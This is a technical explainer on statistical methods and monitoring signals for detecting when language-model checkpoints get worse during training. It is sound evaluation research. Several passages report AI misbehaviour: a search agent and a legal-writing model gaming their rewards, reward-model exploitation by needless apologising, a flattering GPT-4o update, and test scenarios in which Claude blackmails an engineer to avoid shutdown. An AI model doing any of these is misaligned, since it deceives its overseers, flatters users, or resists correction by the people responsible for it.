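Accuracy fell from 70% to 68%. On 900 questions the result did not change, so those questions say nothing about which checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 100 would be as likely to flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is

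$$p=\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}}\approx 0.028$$

This is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for detecting declines. A one-sided test counts only evidence that the model got worse, so the developer must choose it before seeing the scores.

Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error of the drop from 1.0 to 2.1 points and the p-value to about 0.17. Most developers would dismiss such a drop as noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical compressed model, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

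In one study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 25,282 questions. Rerunning it, or changing the software or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the results between right and wrong, with no significant decline. Storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). A different compressed version flipped almost as many, 8.7%, but did not get worse. The number of flips is therefore a poor sign of decline, and a better test is whether more results flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

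### How many questions a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a decline of a given size. If a share *f* of results flip, the measured drop has a standard error of about √(*f*/*N*) on *N* questions. At the 5% level, the drop must exceed 1.645 standard errors to count as significant. For the measured drop to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true drop δ must lie another 0.842 standard errors above it:

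$$\delta=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

| Results that flip | Questions to find a 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | **6,200** | 1,550 | 690 |
| 30% | 18,600 | 4,600 | 2,060 |

With 1,000 questions and a 10% flip rate, the test would detect a true 2-point drop only about 64% of the time. A result that isn't significant may therefore mean only that the test was too small. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes reporting "inconclusive" as a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

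The formula assumes that questions flip independently, but a decline may be concentrated in a few subjects. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, corrects for this by multiplying *N* by

$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

where *m* is the average number of questions per subject and *r* is the correlation between the score differences on two questions from the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, two models ranked next to each other differed by 6.6 points. Kotawala's formula called for only 432 independent questions to detect that gap. With *r* at just 0.036, the requirement rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

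### What changes with checkpoints from a training run

Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, which usually give much the same answers as the originals. Training can change far more answers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning or RL, models went from right to wrong on 6.1% to 16% of benchmark questions, even though overall performance improved. The models must therefore have gained more correct answers than they lost, so the total flip rate was more than twice the reported figure. A developer needs correspondingly more questions to detect a real decline.

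One of Kübler and colleagues' shortcuts is also riskier when the change comes from training. They ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and found that they could drop the questions whose results never changed, nearly half of MMLU-Pro, and still keep most of the flips that compression caused. But training may destroy an ability that used to be completely reliable, and the shortened benchmark would be missing the questions that would show the loss.

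Sampling several answers to each question helps catch partial losses. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked training problems that a model had once solved on every attempt. In 21% of 1,275 later checks, the model got the problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. Sampling only one answer per check would have missed many of these losses.

When each checkpoint answers every question several times, the developer compares their success rates on each question, using a permutation test instead of McNemar's. For each question, a program randomly swaps the two checkpoints' scores or leaves them alone. It then recalculates the average drop across all questions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a drop at least as large as the observed one.

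Even a very small p-value applies only to the two checkpoints tested. The next checkpoint may recover, and a run with another seed may never decline. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the chance of the later checkpoint doing worse in all of five separate runs would be 1 in 32. Comparing two training methods can take many more runs. With the 4.4-point standard deviation between seeds, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 60 runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 1 point, three or four runs of each would be enough.

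### Averaging neighboring checkpoints

Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one checkpoint from each run, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

The improvement was large because the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from the model's varying answers. Averaging *K* results reduces only the second kind, so the standard error is proportional to

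$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{K}}$$

The noise is 1.01 for one checkpoint and 0.48 for an average of five, so averaging should make the gap look about 2.1 times as large relative to the noise, close to what Wang found. Averaging would help less on a benchmark where the choice of questions matters more. It also blurs sudden changes, so a wide window can hide a decline that has just begun.

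Some benchmarks are noisier than others. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest score gap between any two comparable models, divided by the models' average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average. If a group of models averages 35% and ranges from 30% to 40%, and one model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10/0.5 = 20.

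To compare sources of noise, researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in half and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore find the noisy benchmarks by comparing the last checkpoints of one run, without training more models.

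Scoring models by the probability they give to the text of the correct answer, rather than by accuracy, often improved the signal-to-noise ratio. It rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. This method suits base models better than reasoning models, which may reach the right answer in words that differ from the reference. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will detect a particular decline, because the signal measures differences between models, while detecting a decline depends on the size of the drop relative to the noise.

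### Fifty tests, two or three false alarms

An average score can hide a decline in one ability, so developers test many abilities separately. But if nothing has changed, 50 tests at the 5% significance level give 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/50, 0.05/49, 0.05/48 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the declines it reports. It finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than its rank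 times 0.05/50, then reports that decline and all those before it.

Here are the four smallest p-values in an invented set of 50, with all the others well above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |

One decline is significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably more useful for a first screening, since the developer can retest those three abilities on new questions. Stricter thresholds also require more questions. With Bonferroni and 50 tests, detecting a 1-point drop at a 10% flip rate takes about 15,500 questions, compared with 6,200 without the correction.

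Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the tests for a developer who only needs to know whether the model got worse anywhere. Their pooled test adds up the flips from all tasks, which works best for a small decline spread across many of them. Their max-drop test takes the task with the strongest evidence of decline and uses simulation to estimate how strong that evidence would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values. For one compressed model, the pooled p-value was 0.21 and the max-drop p-value was 0.014, which suggests the damage was concentrated in one or a few tasks. Reporting a decline when any of the three tests is significant can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

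Adding questions until a drop becomes significant also produces false alarms. Kotawala describes thresholds that stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results, but on MMLU-Pro they required 2.15 times as many questions.

### Peaks that aren't there

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and their scores are independent and normally distributed around 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will average about 71.9%, because the highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The last checkpoint's score will average only 70%, so training will seem to have gone on too long even though the model never got worse.

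An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the developer chose both checkpoints in advance. If the developer instead picks the highest score and compares it with the last one at the 5% level, the test will report a decline on about a third of such flat curves.

One correction is to choose the best checkpoint on one set of questions and compare it with the last checkpoint on a different set, so that lucky answers on the first set don't inflate its score in the comparison. But some checkpoints really are slightly better than their neighbors, because the weights fluctuate during training. New questions would confirm that advantage even if training had not begun to do harm. To show harm, the developer has to compare averages over several checkpoints or find the same decline in other training runs.

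*Budget Internalization* (2026) guards against false peaks by reporting two checkpoints for each run, the one with the best validation score and the one at step 300, which was fixed in advance. The study tested whether RL with a limited reasoning budget helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones. This pattern appeared at both checkpoints in all 18 runs (six training conditions with three seeds each), so a lucky choice of checkpoint cannot explain it.

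### Testing for an inverted U

Researchers often test for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic curve and checking whether it bends downward. This is especially misleading for training curves, which tend to rise steeply and then flatten. For example, if the scores of 20 checkpoints rise exactly as the logarithm of the checkpoint number, the best-fitting quadratic still peaks near checkpoint 18 and then falls.

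Simonsohn (2025) explains in *Bending Over Backwards* that a quadratic has to bend to fit the steep early rise and then cannot stay flat. A published study had used a quadratic to conclude that people are most creative with moderate AI use. Simonsohn reanalyzed the data with a method that doesn't assume a quadratic shape and found no significant inverted U (p = 0.81).

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) introduced that method, which fits one straight line to the low values of the input and another to the high values. The test finds an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. The fit must allow a gap between the lines, because forcing them to meet can produce false positives. An algorithm sets the break between them to strengthen the evidence for the weaker line, which weakens the evidence for the stronger one. The standard errors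 should also allow for noise that varies across the data. In one example without that adjustment, the false-positive rate was about 20%.

The usual standard errors also assume independent observations, but neighboring checkpoints share most of their training and answer the same questions. For training runs, it is safer to fix the breakpoint using one run, then fit the two lines separately in several new runs. The more consistently the second line falls across those new runs, the stronger the evidence for a decline.

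### Comparing calibration

McNemar's test doesn't work for expected calibration error (ECE), which comes from groups of answers rather than from an average of separate question scores. A paired bootstrap does the job instead:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep both checkpoints' answers and confidences.
3. Calculate both ECEs from scratch, including the bins, and subtract one from the other.
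4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If that interval excludes zero, the change is significant at the 5% level. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) used this procedure to compare two ways of scoring images for safety. Averaging over prompts significantly improved ECE in 12 of 14 comparisons and significantly worsened it in the other two. When each question has several answers, the developer should still draw whole questions, since answers to the same question are not independent.

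Calibration estimates from small groups of questions are noisy. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) judged one subgroup of 26 questions too small for a stable interval. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also biased upward, because it counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. In a bin of 20 answers at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 8 points by chance. With 500 answers, the average gap is 1.6 points. If training moves most answers into one high-confidence bin, this bias shrinks, which can hide part of a real decline in calibration.

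The bootstrap is least reliable when the true calibration error is small. In simulations, *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for well-calibrated models contained the true error much less often than they should. It offers a better interval for a version of ECE based on squared gaps. The Brier score is an easier cross-check, but changes in accuracy can also affect it.

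Evaluators also need to compare each checkpoint's confidence with that checkpoint's own accuracy. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which questions they could solve. Some forms of fine-tuning badly damaged the models' ability to solve them, so the researchers retested every trained model before judging its predictions. If they had used the results from before training, a model could have been marked correct for predicting that it could solve questions it no longer could.

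## What should developers watch during training, and when should they stop?

A significance test can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but only after developers have chosen what to measure. During a run, they mostly see the training loss and the reward, and both can look fine while the model gets worse.

### Why loss and reward can't show the decline

In pretraining and fine-tuning, the loss covers only the training examples, so it can keep falling while the model forgets whatever they leave out.

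In RL, the loss doesn't measure error. Many methods draw a group of answers to each question and score each answer relative to the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get +0.75 each and the wrong ones −0.25. If six are right, they get +0.25 each and the wrong ones −0.75. Both sets add up to zero, so the loss doesn't show whether the model is right 25% or 75% of the time. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the loss was exactly zero on 70% of steps, although the model was learning steadily from the rest.

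Developers can't detect flaws in a reward by watching the reward alone. Verma trained a small search agent, a model that looks up information before answering, on a reward that added points for correctness to points for using its sources, keeping costs down and avoiding repeated searches. The reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent made up for the lost correctness points with points that were easier to earn. Logging each part of the reward separately can reveal this. Scaling the extra points by the answer's correctness, so that a wrong answer earned none, fixed the problem.

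### Signals that can show it

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measure kept out of training | New answers from every checkpoint, and a way to judge them | Until the next evaluation | Errors that the judge shares with the reward |
| Accuracy by task type | Enough questions for each type | Until the next evaluation | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Calibration and abstention | Little extra, if the test includes unanswerable questions | Until the next evaluation, or longer if there are few answers | Confidence that is right on average but the same for every answer |
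| KL divergence | Almost none | None | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Correlation of proxy reward with quality | Independent scores for a sample of training answers | As long as it takes to collect the sample | A drop that affects all answers equally |
| Score against reasoning budget | A separate test at each budget | Often long, because developers can afford it only at a few checkpoints | Budgets that nobody tested |

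The first signal matters most, and it is more important for it to be independent of the training reward than to be sophisticated. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured user approval, which was also part of the reward, so that measure was not an independent check. The test also has to be large enough to give a reliable score. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

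Developers should count right, wrong and missing answers separately. In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, where a reward for sounding like a lawyer made answers so long that the token limit cut off their conclusions, the logged measure of quality gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. The results on 320 questions show how much that average can hide:

| | Right | Wrong | Missing | Average score |
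|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| After training | 7% | 4% | 89% | 0.03 |

The average barely moved because right and wrong answers disappeared together.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy reward and this measure over a moving window. It stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. That correctly showed that the reward had nothing to do with correctness, but it could not show when the damage began. A second measure, the regret gap, compares the two gains since the start of training:

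$$\text{regret gap}=\text{gain in proxy reward}-\alpha\times\text{gain in true reward}$$

The factor α converts one scale to the other. The researchers estimated it from the first 10% of the run, about 48 steps, assuming the two rewards still moved together. But accuracy had already dropped 17 points by step 45. Calibrating the gap on those steps can include early damage in the baseline, so it is safer to estimate α from answers the model wrote before training.

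Reward can also correlate strongly with answer quality even if the reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones, because easy questions tend to raise both. Comparing several answers to the same question avoids this.

KL divergence is most useful for deciding when to test. A sudden rise is a good reason to run an extra evaluation, but a small value doesn't rule out a problem, as the legal run showed. Testing each checkpoint at several reasoning budgets catches declines that testing only at the usual budget would miss. For example, a model might improve from 62% to 64% at its usual budget while falling from 68% to 63% at a longer one.

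Several signals together are easier to interpret than any one alone. Verma suggests these readings for RL with right-or-wrong rewards:

| Reward | Groups whose answers all got the same reward | Held-out score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or some | Not yet moving | Progress may not show yet, so continue |
| Flat | Most | Flat | The model has too little to learn from, so change the data or reward |
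| Flat | Most | Rising | The model is learning from the remaining questions, so continue |
| Rising | Any | Falling | The model is exploiting the reward, so stop and examine it |

In Verma's runs, the curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were very weak evidence that the model had stopped improving. The delay will differ in other runs. A developer can estimate how far the reward trails the held-out score by shifting one curve along the step axis until it best matches the other.

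### An automatic stopping rule

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, turned the held-out score into a rule for services that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs:

1. Evaluate the model at regular intervals, by default after every 15% of the planned run.
2. If the score is lower than the previous one, add 1 to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. When the counter reaches 2, stop the run and free its GPUs.
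4. Keep the checkpoint with the best score.

The training curves were simulated, so this is a test of the rule on invented data and not on real language models. Each simulation had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it rose to the end, apart from noise. The training loss leveled off at about the same point in both. The rule saw only the scores and had to work out which runs were bad:

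| Stopping rule | Bad runs caught (recall) | Stops that were justified (precision) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in score | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |

The false-alarm rates probably understate how often the rules stop healthy RLHF runs. The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate on healthy ones should be 100%, not 64.5%. The lower figure makes sense only if it also counts the other fine-tuning jobs, which that rule never stops. For healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

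Compared with the same scheduler without early stopping, EvalStop finished jobs 9.4% sooner on average and cut the share of computation used after a job's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. Requiring only one fall before stopping ended more jobs early (127 instead of 93) but risked reacting to noise, while requiring four almost never stopped a job.

More frequent evaluation saved more computation. The last column below is not from the study. It gives the chance that noise alone produces two successive falls at some point in a run, if the model's true score is flat and the noise in each evaluation is independent:

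| Evaluation interval | Planned computation saved | Evaluations per run | Chance of stopping a flat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% | 20 | 97% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 10 | 77% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 6 | 52% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 5 | 42% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 3 | 17% |

At 30% intervals, the model is scored 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through training. A bad run is still near its peak at 60%, so its score rarely has time to fall twice. At 5% intervals, the rule reacts much faster, but it would also stop almost any run that had leveled off. Three scores in random order have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row, and frequent scoring gives this many chances to happen. The simulated healthy runs never leveled off completely, which helps explain the low false-alarm rate. Stopping a flat run does little harm if the model has nothing left to learn, but it is a mistake if the run is about to improve.

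Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise. When its standard deviation increased from 0.05 to 0.12, the share of bad runs the rule caught fell from 88.9% to 69.6%, and the false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 14.0%. They say the main missing test is replaying the rule on real training logs.

The rule can also miss real declines that start before the first evaluation. In the 476-step legal run, the default schedule would have first evaluated the model at about step 71, well after the 17-point drop. Since the rule compares each score only with the previous one, it also needs a score from before training to detect a drop that early.

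### Cheap early warnings

Frequent evaluation takes a lot of computing time, mainly because the model has to write out its answers. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal states whether the model will answer a question correctly. The main model only has to read the question, so testing a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model took about 3 minutes instead of 47. For a version that reasons at length, the probe was 232 times as fast as an ordinary evaluation.

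Across six benchmarks, the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance) at distinguishing questions the model would usually get right from those it wouldn't. Predictions based on the model's loss reached only 0.58. A probe trained on an early checkpoint still scored about 0.75 on the last one, so developers don't need to train a new probe for each checkpoint. Training the first probe requires a full evaluation on thousands of training questions.

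For detecting a decline, though, the probe has to predict how much the average score will drop. The researchers tested this by adding noise to a checkpoint's weights:

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| With weak noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| With strong noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The probe predicted a drop of 6 points when the real one was more than 20, and about 1 point when the real one was 4, so it captured less than a third of each drop. Its AUROC hardly changed because it still ranked easier questions above harder ones. Random noise may also affect a model's internals differently than a bad reward does. A falling prediction is therefore a good reason to run a full evaluation, but a steady one is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

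Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, looked for overoptimization in a model's internal states. They sorted the model's responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, for example by apologizing needlessly. Then they compared the model's last-layer states for pairs of responses. The average similarity was 0.75 between normal responses, 0.67 between exploiting ones, and 0.45 between a normal response and an exploiting one.

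The two groups were clearly different, but people had already identified them, and the researchers did not test whether developers could use the difference as a warning during a run. A new way of exploiting the reward might not resemble the old ones. The researchers also found that the states for the same response change as training goes on, so a developer would have to reprocess the reference responses at every checkpoint.

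Verma recommends watching entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, because in those runs it changed before KL divergence, reward or test scores did. Logging it adds almost no overhead. But successful RL often lowers entropy too, so developers need test scores to interpret a drop.

### When a fall is not a reason to stop

In some models, the error on new examples falls, rises, and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A rule that stops training after two bad scores would miss the second improvement.

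Researchers usually produce double descent by giving some training examples wrong labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the double descent in its experiment disappeared without the wrong labels. It also reports that the network's internal representations got worse as the error rose. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) found that simple networks learned to separate clean examples from mislabeled ones internally. They could then fit the wrong labels and still do well on new examples, which is called benign overfitting.

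Wrong labels may not be the only cause. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), large networks that classified particle collisions showed the effect when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The unbalanced dataset was also nearly nine times as large, so dataset size could also explain the difference.

The second improvement may not last either. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that generate data by removing noise step by step. In the larger models, the test loss reached its first minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and then fell again. But every model that was powerful enough eventually went back to memorizing its training data.

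None of these experiments involved RL on a language model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that a related effect, in which error rises and then falls again as models get larger, generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. Double descent is therefore a weak reason to continue a failing RL run. A temporary dip is more likely to come from a delay between learning and its effect on the score.

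Developers can also resume training after they stop. If they save the optimizer's state along with the weights, they can continue a copy of the run for a fixed number of steps while keeping the best earlier checkpoint. If the extra training doesn't help, they have only wasted some computation.

### Tests wear out

A test is useful only while its questions fairly represent what the developer cares about. Training on questions like those on the test can raise the score without improving much else.

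In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with tests of behavior. The tests place Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with more of this data.

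Training on test-like cases improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The test could no longer detect the problem that remained. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it reduces their "ability to detect misalignment".

Training on quite different material, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, worked better. This set had only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many, but it lowered the rate on the original tests just as much, and the model also did better in the audits. Because the training data looked so unlike the tests, the improved test score was better evidence of a general change.

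These experiments measured misbehavior, not accuracy, but the same problem applies to any score developers monitor. A test also becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose checkpoints, data or settings, even if none of its questions enter training. Developers therefore need a second set of questions used only to confirm results, and some tests that differ in form from everything in the training data.

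### A changed setting can pass for a worse model

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Users found Claude less intelligent |
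| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it on every later turn | March 26 | April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction limiting the length of its messages | April 16 | April 20 | Programming quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

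The same confusion can arise during training if someone changes the prompt, the token limit or the software between two evaluations. Two evaluations of one of Verma's checkpoints, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not yet been able to explain the difference. Developers can check for this by rerunning an old checkpoint under the current settings. If its score has dropped too, the test setup caused the drop, not the training.

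Anthropic responded by promising to run broader evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to use a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version that customers get.

### A worked plan for an RL run

Suppose a developer plans 1,000 steps of RL, with 64 questions per step and 16 answers to each question. The numbers below are illustrative and would need adjusting for another run.

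Before training, the developer settles the prompts, sampling settings, token limits and software for all evaluations. The main test has 2,000 questions on the target task, with an answer key. Six other tests of 500 questions each cover older abilities, factual recall and unanswerable questions. The model states its confidence in every answer. The developer runs the starting model on all the tests three times to measure how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed. The developer also keeps two more sets of questions, each twice as large, sealed.

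During training, the developer runs the tests at steps 10, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps. Testing starts early because the legal run went wrong within 45 steps. At steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, the model also answers 500 questions at a shorter and a longer reasoning budget. Together, these tests take about 129,000 answers, compared with roughly a million for the training itself. The software also logs KL divergence, entropy, response length and each part of the reward at every step. A sudden change in any of these leads to an extra evaluation but never stops the run by itself.

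An alarm requires the same problem at two evaluations in a row:

| Measure | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main test | 3 points below its best earlier score |
| Score on a smaller test | 6 points below its best earlier score |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.05 above the starting model's, with a 95% interval for the change that excludes zero |
| Missing or cut-off answers | 5 points above the starting model's rate |

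The accuracy thresholds assume that 20% of results flip between checkpoints. The standard error of a difference is then 1 point on the main test and 2 points on a smaller one, so each threshold is three standard errors. Unlike EvalStop, this rule isn't triggered by small successive falls. If the model's true score stays flat, the main test has about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over the whole run. If the true score is flat for ten evaluations and then drops by exactly 3 points, the next two evaluations will both cross the threshold 83% of the time.

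After an alarm, the developer pauses the run and saves its full state. The developer first reruns the starting model under the current settings, then reads about 50 answers that went from right to wrong, looking for simple causes such as missing final lines. If neither check explains the drop, the developer opens one sealed set of questions and uses it to compare the two checkpoints that caused the alarm with the best earlier checkpoint and the one before it. With 4,000 questions on the main task, a drop of about 1.7 points is significant at the 1% level.

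What happens next depends on the result:

- If the starting model's score dropped too, the developer repairs the test setup and repeats the evaluations.
- If the sealed set shows no decline, the run resumes.
- If it confirms a decline on the main task, the developer restores the best earlier checkpoint and changes the reward, data or learning rate before continuing, since the same recipe would probably fail again.
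- If only an older ability declined, the developer compares the loss with a limit set before the run, such as 5 points. Beyond that limit, the developer goes back to the earlier checkpoint and mixes in training data for the lost ability.

If the developer suspects a temporary dip, they can continue a copy of the paused run for up to 100 more steps, the longest delay Verma observed. The copy replaces the restored checkpoint only if it does better on the second sealed set.
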